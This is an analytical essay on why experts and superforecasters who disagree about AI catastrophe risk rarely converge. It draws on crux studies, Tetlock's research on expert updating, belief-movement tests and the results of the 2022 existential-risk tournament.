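Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. At a compromise probability of about 22%, learning the answer should remove 5.35% of their disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as a gap shrinking from 22.7 to 21.48 points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. In log odds, the expected gap falls from 5.00 to 4.92, or by less than 2%. By any of these measures, the best crux that 22 people found in two months would leave almost all of the disagreement in place.

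Blake's forecast hardly changes whatever the evaluators find. The gap narrows if they find nothing, because Yael becomes less worried, and widens to 30 points if they find the abilities.

Even the small expected convergence depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9% and Blake's barely differ. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. The 5% therefore comes mostly from Blake's prediction that the years to 2030 will reassure Yael, and Yael's doubts about that make it smaller.

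The skeptics gave most of the cruxes a lower chance than the worried group did, which helps explain the minus signs in the last column of the first table. When a crux is bad news, such as a dangerous ability or a war, the skeptics expect the worried group to be pleasantly surprised, and the question tends to be convergent. When a crux is good news, they expect the worried group to be disappointed. Riley, who was in the worried group, started at 30% and would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, or rise to 33.8% if they did not. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance. Claire, a skeptic whose forecast would not change either way, gave it 1%. The question is strongly divergent for this pair because both think the halving is unlikely, and although it would halve the gap between them, the gap grows without it. Questions about a pause in AI development, a fall in AI investment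 and a package of AI policies were also divergent.

People can also disagree about whether an event is good or bad news. The worried group's most informative question, which had a later date, was whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2070. It was worth 8.93% of their maximum. Across both camps, ten people said such growth would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Vincent and Stella were in the same camp but would update in opposite directions. Vincent would go to 60% if the growth came and 13.9% if it did not, reasoning that AI powerful enough to transform the economy is powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would go to 1% if it came and 19.8% if it did not. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so to Stella a positive answer meant that people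 had learned to control very powerful systems. By Bayes' rule, the growth has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 for Vincent and about 1/11 for Stella.

### Why the near term explains so little

The two camps disagree about the years from 2030 to 2100 in a way that no near-term question can test. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the worried group. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

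Both groups also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The worried group put the chance of at least one of them before 2100 at 35%, and the skeptics put it at 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%, so a good part of the disagreement is about timing. The skeptics expected physical robots, wide deployment and the last few difficult tasks to take much longer than the software. They would expect an uneventful 2030 even if AI became very dangerous two centuries later.

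The skeptics' low forecasts also limit how far they can expect to move, because a forecast should equal the average of what the forecaster expects to believe later. During the study, one skeptic saw perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast in the next seven years, almost certainly upward. They realized that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

The two groups had different habits of reasoning. Teshi, a worried participant, described the skeptics as listing the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplying their probabilities, which gives a small number. The worried group listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiplied those probabilities. Either method can turn a handful of moderate probabilities into near certainty, and a single answer in 2030 changes only one factor in the product. This seems to me the most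 plausible explanation for why well-informed people could listen to each other for eight weeks without changing their minds, though the study supports it only with participants' own words and did not test it directly.

### Objections to the study

Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the worried participants. The results therefore describe two selected camps of eleven, and a random sample of AI researchers would probably include many people in between. The XPT had already found a large divide between AI experts and superforecasters, though, so the recruiters did not invent the camps. The organizers checked how the small numbers affected the rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the same participants, allowing repeats. The worried group's top questions stayed near the top.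 The skeptics' best question beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws, but much of the order below it was noise.

The organizers never asked people for forecasts assuming a crux would *not* happen. They calculated those from the other three answers, as in Alice's case, and the calculation can magnify small errors. Suppose someone puts the catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux an 80% chance. If their forecast assuming the crux happens is also 25%, the calculated forecast assuming it doesn't is 25%. If they say 27% instead, the calculated forecast drops to 17%. Few people can tell 25% from 27% after ten minutes' thought. But the method forces each person's forecasts to be consistent, and people asked for all four numbers might well give inconsistent ones.

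A more serious limitation is that nobody gave forecasts for combinations of cruxes. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. Three independent signs of that strength would raise the same person's forecast to about 51%. Real signs would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but nobody knows by how much. The finding that one crux closes about 5% of the gap is therefore a very poor guide to the effect of a decade of evidence.

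Perhaps better questions exist, and Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to find them. They also suggest that no single question is likely to settle a large disagreement, because if one could, people would already disagree less. I don't find this fully convincing. The ideal pair described earlier disagree by 39 points and have such a question, because they also disagree about economic growth. In the data, the camps did have large near-term disagreements, but not about questions that would change their forecasts much. The worried group gave mandatory testing of AI an 80% chance and the skeptics gave it 10%, but the answer would change neither side's median forecast.

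The method also assumes that people on both sides think in terms of the same events. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another exercise, in which forecasters put their own probabilities into the structure of someone else's reasoning and see what forecast results. This could show whether two people disagree about the steps of an argument or about the probabilities assigned to them, which is hard to learn from a list of cruxes that are all tied to the same final question.

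### Getting better questions from experts

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better cruxes. They interviewed AI experts and turned the answers into simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how each event changes the probabilities of others. Unlike a flat list of 33 questions, such a tree can show that a question matters only if something else happens first.

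The project involved 21 AI experts and ran from May 2022 to October 2023. To test the results, eight superforecasters gave conditional forecasts on the experts' questions and on the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The questions from the trees that resolve in 2030 had, on average, nine times the value of information of the popular questions (p = 0.025). This is good evidence that popular questions are a poor guide to the long run, which fits the low scores for growth and coding in the 2023 study. It is weaker evidence that the experts' questions are informative, because superforecasters tend to think extinction from AI is very unlikely, and nine times a very small value may still be small. The superforecasters were also only predicting how far their forecasts would move.

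In August 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a public version, *Conditional Trees*, where anyone can forecast whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, along with four of the most informative nearer-term indicators. For each indicator, forecasters also state the chance of the catastrophe if the indicator happens and the chance if it does not, so no one has to calculate the second from the first.

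### How reliable conditional forecasts are

All these scores depend on people knowing what they would think in situations they haven't faced. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well people can do this, and some of their own results are discouraging. They asked about the pair of escalating AI disasters twice. In the ten-minute version, the worried group's median forecast would rise to 37% if the disasters happened, but in the hour-long version it would fall slightly, to 17%. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

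Almost all the forecasts were internally consistent. Out of 647 sets, the organizers dropped six because the numbers contradicted each other even after participants had a chance to revise them, and another seven because they implied an implausible 0% or 100%. Consistent numbers can still be wrong, and some sets will pass the check by luck.

People may also interpret the same condition differently. Asked how likely a catastrophe would be if the United States passed strict AI laws, some may consider the effect of the laws, which might make people safer. Others may consider what kind of world would pass such laws, perhaps one in which AI has already done something frightening. Most participants seem to have taken the second reading, so we can't tell from their answers whether they thought a policy would help. People also imagine different versions of the same event. Asked about an AI that resists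 being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture it defying governments, while a skeptic pictures a laboratory demonstration that barely meets the criteria. They might agree entirely once they saw which of the two had happened.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check because only one branch happens. If evaluators find dangerous abilities, nobody will learn what would have followed if they had not. In a strategy game, researchers could check both branches by restarting from the same saved position many times, sorting the runs by whether some event occurred, and comparing how often each side won in the two groups. AI forecasters would be convenient subjects because one copy of a model can say what it would forecast if the event occurred, and a fresh copy with no memory of that answer can make a forecast after seeing the event. Success in a game with fixed rules would still be only modest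 evidence of skill at forecasting events over a century.

A simpler check is to wait for the condition to happen and ask the same people again. This happened by accident in the 2023 study. Worried participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but within the same two months, three participants lowered theirs because of the policy response, one of them from 60% to 30%.

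## Whether experts move as far as they said they would

The psychologist Philip Tetlock deliberately ran this kind of check in a project that began in the 1980s and lasted almost twenty years. He collected forecasts from specialists in politics and economics, who typically had a doctorate and about twelve years of experience. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) became famous for the finding that they barely beat giving every outcome the same probability. One chapter examines how the experts revised their views after events. Before an event, experts said how likely an outcome was if their own view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival's view was correct. After the event, Tetlock asked how confident they still were in their own view and compared the change with the one their earlier answers implied.

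### How large the change should have been

Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a government has broad popular support, while her rival thinks it rules only through fear. She gives it an 80% chance of surviving the next five years if she is right, and 30% if he is. Then the government falls. She had given that outcome a 20% chance under her view and 70% under his, so by Bayes' rule she should multiply her odds of being right by 20/70, from 4:1 to 8:7. That lowers her confidence from 80% to 53%. If the government had survived, her confidence should have risen to 91%. The drop is larger than the rise because she expected the government to survive.

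How much of the required change experts made depended on their style of thinking. Tetlock placed them on a scale between hedgehogs and foxes, names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea, while foxes draw on many smaller ideas, distrust grand theories and can live with conflicting information. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, reports that when a result surprised them, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

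In the example, a typical fox would end at 64% and a typical hedgehog at 75%. Both move in the right direction, but their disagreement with the rival may still grow. Suppose the rival started out 80% sure of his own view, agreed with the expert about all the likelihoods, and now updates fully on his success. The chance he gives her view falls from 20% to 6.7%.

| How the losing expert responds | Her confidence in her view | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
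|---|---|---|---|
| Before the government falls | 80% | 60 | 2.77 |
| Full update | 53% | 47 | 2.77 |
| 59% of the update (fox) | 64% | 58 | 3.23 |
| 19% of the update (hedgehog) | 75% | 68 | 3.73 |

Two perfect Bayesians would have moved 13 points closer together. If the expert whose forecast failed is a fox, the two converge much less than that, and if she is a hedgehog, they end up further apart than before on both measures. An expert who updates fully after successes but makes only 19% of the correction after failures will also grow more confident over time. The expert in the example should expect her future confidence to average 80%, but it would average 86%.

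These percentages compare how far experts moved with how far their earlier statements implied they should, so a gap may mean that the earlier statements were wrong rather than that the experts were stubborn. When asked how likely an outcome is under a rival's theory, people may describe a caricature of that theory and so overstate how well the outcome tests it. If the expert's considered figures for the government's fall were 35% under her own view and 50% under her rival's, her confidence should only have dropped to 74%, and the hedgehog's move to 75% would be nearly right. Following Bayes' rule strictly is also not always wise when the model behind the likelihoods is wrong. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) offers a theoretical argument that some other ways of updating can then do better.

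Some of Tetlock's other findings suggest that the experts were at fault at both stages. If a forecaster is 80% sure of her view, and thinks the government has an 80% chance of surviving if she is right and a 30% chance if she is wrong, she should put its overall chance at 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. Collins reports that few experts spontaneously did this. They almost always calculated the odds as though their own view were correct, which in this case would mean saying 80%. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, which would have left them with less reason to change their views.

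For convergence, it matters little which stage is to blame, because either way people overstate how far new evidence will move them. The median skeptic in the 2023 study expected to raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous AI abilities. They would reach only 0.63% if they moved the same share of that distance as Tetlock's foxes, and 0.27% if they moved the same share as his hedgehogs. These estimates are rough at best, since Tetlock's experts were updating their confidence in a view of politics, while the skeptics would be updating a tiny probability. Most of the skeptics were also superforecasters, who are probably closer to foxes.

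A panel can still be useful even if its members learn slowly. The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors were in different directions and canceled out.

### Excuses, good and bad

Tetlock became interested in failed predictions after watching political advisers in the 1980s. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, advisers on both sides found ways to explain their mistakes. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure," because nobody's opinion depended on what happened.

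The experts in his project had similar explanations. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that summarized the book, lists three: the timing was off, it was a close call, or it was bad luck. Any of these can be a good reason to keep one's opinion, depending on the details.

Experts sometimes excuse a failed forecast by saying that it almost came true. In 1995, voters in Quebec rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. An analyst who had forecast that sovereignty would win was wrong about the winner but nearly right about public opinion, and the margin is better evidence about Quebec than the name of the winning side. She can fairly update less than she had promised. By the same reasoning, an analyst who forecast the actual result should take less credit for it. Tetlock's experts often said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost none said this about a rival's.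 The excuse is also much weaker if the close call is only imagined, as when an expert says that a coup would have succeeded if one general had been braver.

An expert can reasonably say that a predicted event will still happen later if that fits the dates she gave beforehand. Suppose she is 80% sure of a theory under which a regime has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and the chance is 1% under her rival's theory. After five years without a collapse, she should still be 71% sure, because the regime had a 59% chance of lasting that long under her theory. After fifteen years, she should be 49% sure. If she had instead said that collapse within five years was 90% likely under her theory, she should be only 30% sure after five years without one. Saying "not yet" is therefore legitimate for an expert who said from the start that the event might take decades, but evasive for one who extends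 the deadline each time it passes and never lowers her confidence.

Some hedgehogs made a broader version of this defense, saying that the questions covered too short a period to reveal the great trends they had identified. Any one of them might have been right, but they were ideologically diverse and believed in different trends, so only a few could be right about the long run.

**An outside shock intervened.** Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that a market reform will bring growth, and an earthquake then destroys the country's main port. If the earthquake was equally likely under her theory and her rival's, and would have ruined the economy under both, the lack of growth has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she has no reason to update. If the shock was instead a banking crisis, and her rival had said all along that the banks were fragile, she would have reason to update, because his theory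 made the crisis more likely. She also can't excuse the failed prediction just by saying that the world is full of surprises, because the 20% chance she gave to being wrong already allowed for them.

A related defense of a forecast such as "if the government does this, that will follow" is that the government never did it. If that is true, the forecast has not failed. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a chapter on the same line of research, follows experts' reactions as events appeared to confirm or refute such conditional forecasts. Experts can usually argue about whether a half-hearted reform met the condition, but one who called the reform genuine while it seemed to be working should not call it half-hearted once it fails.

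Some experts defended a wrong forecast as "the right mistake", saying they had exaggerated a danger because it is better to be safe than sorry. This can justify preparing for an unlikely disaster, but not calling it likely. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for such defenses, and for near misses, but no adjustment raised the hedgehogs' scores to match the foxes'.

The written criteria and deadlines in forecasting tournaments make most of these excuses harder to use. That may change how people think as well as how they score. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. Harford guesses that good forecasting requires an open mind. If so, part of any convergence in a tournament would come from the discipline of making forecasts, regardless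 of how the questions resolved.

### Too much movement

Open-mindedness can also make forecasts less accurate. In another of Tetlock's exercises, experts first estimated the chance that Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. Then they gave probabilities for many detailed scenarios combining different election results, referendums and economic downturns. The total rose to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among the foxes, who apparently found it easier to believe each new scenario. When the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1 again, the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'.

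People can also overreact to real news, but this is hard to prove. Tetlock's test requires experts to state in advance what each outcome would mean, and for most news nobody has done so. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) test for overreaction using only the forecasts. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the news is about.

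Their simplest example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads. Her forecast starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and it falls to zero by the end of the second toss.

| Tosses | Her forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.25² + 0.50² = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.25² + 0.50² = 0.3125 |
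| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |

Movement averages 0.1875 over the four equally likely cases, though it doesn't equal 0.1875 in any single case. If someone's forecasts on many questions move more than this on average, she is changing her mind more than what she learns justifies.

The proof is short. When a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

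(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A Bayesian's *q* must equal *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a forecast above 50% falls or a forecast below 50% rises. Excess movement therefore means that forecasts tend to drift back toward 50%, as when someone jumps to 80% on exciting news and returns to 60% when the excitement fades. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, overreacting to new information and forgetting old information both cause excess movement, while underreaction and strong enough confirmation bias cause too little movement.

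This test needs a lot of data to show that a forecaster isn't Bayesian. In their opening example, Abigail's forecast that the Republicans will win an election goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her total movement is 0.21 and she ends slightly less certain than she began, but a sensible forecaster could make the same revisions. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, rejecting the Bayesian hypothesis at the 5% threshold on a single question would take total movement of about 2.1, or roughly six moves from 20% to 80% or back.

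A single question can't show that a forecaster updates too little. A politician might be certain to win unless he makes a gaffe, for example, with a tiny chance of a gaffe each day. A Bayesian's forecast that he will win rises slightly each day he doesn't make one, and if he wins, her total movement is close to zero. An observer couldn't tell her from someone who ignores the news. Forecasts of rare disasters have the same structure, so a skeptic whose forecast barely moves for years may be updating correctly.

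Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over three thousand volunteers from the Good Judgment Project. On average, the forecasters showed 20% more movement than their reduction in uncertainty justified. People with a lot of movement on one question tended to have a lot on others, so it seems to be a lasting trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair did better, and their movement nearly equaled the reduction in uncertainty once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Random error in people's answers also adds movement, but the researchers calculate that small errors have little effect and argue that an error large enough to matter is itself a failing.

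Tetlock's experts moved too little and the volunteers moved too much, most likely because they were responding to different kinds of evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. The volunteers mostly saw a stream of small news items about questions that were a few months from being settled. Tetlock's experts saw the final answer to a question they had called a test of their theory, and many had answered it wrongly. If forecasters of long-run risks behave the same way, they will move too much in response to minor news and too little when an important question is settled. A gap between their forecasts that narrows in the week after a dramatic announcement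 could easily reopen.

### Frequent small steps

The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project revised their forecasts often and by small amounts. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of the project's volunteers, who forecast without seeing each other's estimates. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and the typical revision was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and revised them by 11 points at a time.

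To avoid finding patterns by chance, the researchers measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. People who made small, frequent updates were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, and those who made large, infrequent ones were about half a standard deviation less accurate. People who often re-entered the same number were somewhat less accurate, which is consistent with the common concern about people who refuse to change their minds.

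Small updates and frequent updates were both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. People who made small updates were more accurate from the start, and probably moved less because they had less to correct. People who updated often began no better than anyone else, but their forecasts improved more as the question went on. A forecaster with a poor first estimate would gain nothing by making her revisions smaller. Some evidence suggests that people can be taught to make small, frequent updates. Atanasov and colleagues gave about half the volunteers, chosen at random, an hour of training on topics such as base rates, and their accuracy improved by 8–10%. The researchers reported in Scientific American that the trained group went on to update more often and in smaller steps, although the training was not designed to change how people updated.

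The researchers also calculated what would have happened if everyone's updates had been up to 30% smaller or larger. The actual sizes were close to ideal, since increasing them by 20–30% would have improved the final forecasts' scores by only 0.3%. The other study's finding that volunteers in the same tournament moved 20% too much can also be true, because its movement test counts every change along the way, while the simulation scored only the last forecast on each question. For example, someone who goes from 30% to 60% to 40% to 70% on a question that resolves yes has moved too much overall, even though their last forecast was too low.

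Applying these results to forecasts for 2100 is risky because half the questions lasted under three months, and people could repeatedly check their first guesses against outcomes. A worried forecaster who changes her estimate of extinction risk by half a percentage point a year may have the habits of a superforecaster, or she may be a hedgehog who updates only a fifth as much as she should. We can't tell which from her record of updates unless she has also said how particular events would change her estimate.

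The people in the 2023 study have done so. Researchers who return to them should probably ask twice, once soon after each question resolves and once some months later, since the first reaction to a striking result may not last.

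## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its first resolved questions

The XPT collected near-term and long-run forecasts from the same people, so we can check whether those who predicted the next few years well also held distinctive views about the rest of the century. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. It had 172 questions, and the first 38 had answers by mid-2025.

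### What four months of argument left

The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts, then joined teams to compare them, debate, and write up the main reasons on each side. Everyone kept a personal forecast and could revise it until October 31.

The organizers wanted to reward accuracy, but they could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar explains that they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more for predicting it well. The organizers offered prizes for good written arguments too, so participants had a financial reason to try to persuade each other.

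The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes cases where the population falls below 5,000. In the nuclear and AI rows, the experts are specialists in the row's field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 4.0 | 0.74 |
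| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 2.01 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 1.84 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 2.09 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 0.93 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 1.84 |

Debate between the two groups seems to have narrowed these gaps very little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially moved the other. The institute's announcement adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

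Biological risk had no such test. The project's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens in detail could spread dangerous ideas, so the organizers asked about them only once, in a survey after the tournament. The superforecasters' median forecasts for natural and engineered pathogens add up to a 1.8% chance of catastrophe and a 0.012% chance of extinction by 2100.

The institute describes the groups as disagreeing most about AI and least about nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But in log odds, they were almost as far apart on nuclear extinction as on AI extinction. They were much closer on nuclear catastrophe. The institute suggests that they disagreed less about whether a nuclear war would happen than about whether smoke from burning cities would cool the planet enough to kill the survivors.

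The relative gap is also largest for the nearest date. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, a ratio of 200. The ratio is 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100. Humanity's survival to 2030 would not meaningfully test the disagreement, because by Bayes' rule it would shift the odds toward the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002.

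### Why so few people changed their minds

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* summarizes the original hope that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and together they would converge on good answers. Several participants blamed the format when the two groups did not converge.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. The team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous, and their notes often looked hasty. Another participant doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. These are only a few people's memories, but they fit the high dropout rate among the experts.

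The tournament was also short of specialists. About 30 AI experts forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe, but so few answered some technical questions, such as how fast spending on AI would grow, that the organizers pooled them with experts from other fields. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that only about two-thirds of the pooled group specialized in AI or in existential risk generally. Just four nuclear experts forecast whether a nuclear weapon would soon kill more than 1,000 people. The experts were also not a random sample of their professions. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

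Better engagement probably wouldn't have helped much. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director pointed to the smaller 2023 study of AI risk, whose participants spent far longer on each other's arguments but hardly changed their forecasts. He saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought them to agreement.

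Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. They argue that the result would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to embarrass them by proving them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. The same people overestimated how worried everyone else was.

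The second finding suggests a bias, but the first is harder to interpret. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous around 2060 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not she is reasoning well. It is also not obvious that good Bayesians would have converged, since the teams mostly exchanged arguments rather than new observations.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risks. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile civilization is in general, which arguments about computer chips or warhead counts would do little to resolve.

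Outsiders might use reciprocal scores to decide whom to believe. People with high scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median for AI extinction was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, which is only half as far apart in log odds as the medians for the full groups. But that top fifth included only five AI experts, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Those scores may therefore reflect familiarity rather than insight into the future.

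The disagreement mattered less for some decisions than one would expect from the forecasts. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The only exception was in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imagined world that was spending nothing on prevention. They gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI.

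### The first 38 answers

The questions that resolved by mid-2025 covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. AI progressed faster than either group had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred on four tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

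| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts did better on all four questions. The results are not independent, because all four came from the same surge in the abilities of large language models. If they were treated as independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favor the experts on AI progress by 65 to 1. Treating them as one result of average strength gives odds of about 3 to 1. The right figure lies somewhere between, which is decent evidence that the AI experts judged the speed of progress better, although it surprised them too.

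In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters were closer on both questions, though still far off. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were right only about AI.

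These differences roughly canceled out across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between ranking 50th and 97th in a class of 100.

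The typical participant could not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Even the groups' median forecasts, which were much more accurate than individuals' forecasts, only weakly outperformed "no change" and did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A simple rule is hard to beat on such questions over two or three years, and a forecaster who gives weight to a rare event will nearly always lose a little accuracy for it.

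### Accuracy in the short run and beliefs about the long run

Participants' short-run accuracy had a near-zero correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. This was true for every risk the institute examined, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The early results therefore gave little indication of whose forecasts about extinction to trust.

How much does this rule out? If all 169 participants counted, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a result near zero makes a strong link between scores and beliefs unlikely. A link between *skill* and beliefs is harder to exclude, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Luck in the scores shrinks the correlation that researchers can observe:

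observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. Nobody knows how high it was for these 38 questions. If it were 25%, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, and the institute could easily have missed it.

Questions also differ greatly in how much they can reveal about forecasters' skill. The median superforecaster gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and the median nuclear expert gave 2%. This didn't happen, so their Brier scores differ by less than 0.0002. On the Olympiad question, the difference between superforecasters and AI experts is 0.12, almost 700 times as large. A handful of surprises therefore determine who looks skilled in raw Brier scores, and three of the biggest were about AI models doing better on tests than expected.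 Putting every question on the same scale would stop a few from dominating, but it would also make trivial differences between tiny probabilities look like differences in skill.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that in 2022 the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. To the extent that the two sides agreed about the next few years, a correlation near zero was guaranteed before any question resolved, so it is not evidence against either side's view of 2100.

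The AI questions are the exception, since there the groups did disagree and the more worried group did better. A correlation based on accuracy across all subjects can hide this. But would admitting that AI is moving faster bring the superforecasters close to the experts on extinction? The survey after the tournament asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, would arrive by 2070. These are the medians Hadshar reports for those who answered:

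| AI extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 1.8 | 2.20 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 5.0 | 1.84 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 4.0 | 0.89 |

If the superforecasters and experts agreed that AGI will arrive by 2070, the gap between their forecasts for 2100 would shrink by only about a sixth in log odds, and it would widen in percentage points. Extending the horizon by a century triples the superforecasters' forecast but barely raises the experts', so the superforecasters seem to expect any disaster to come slowly. If they became convinced that AGI was coming well before 2070, they might raise their forecast for 2100 more than the middle row suggests, because there would be more years for a disaster to happen. Even so, the benchmark results bear on one step of the argument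 for extinction, and most of the disagreement is about later steps.

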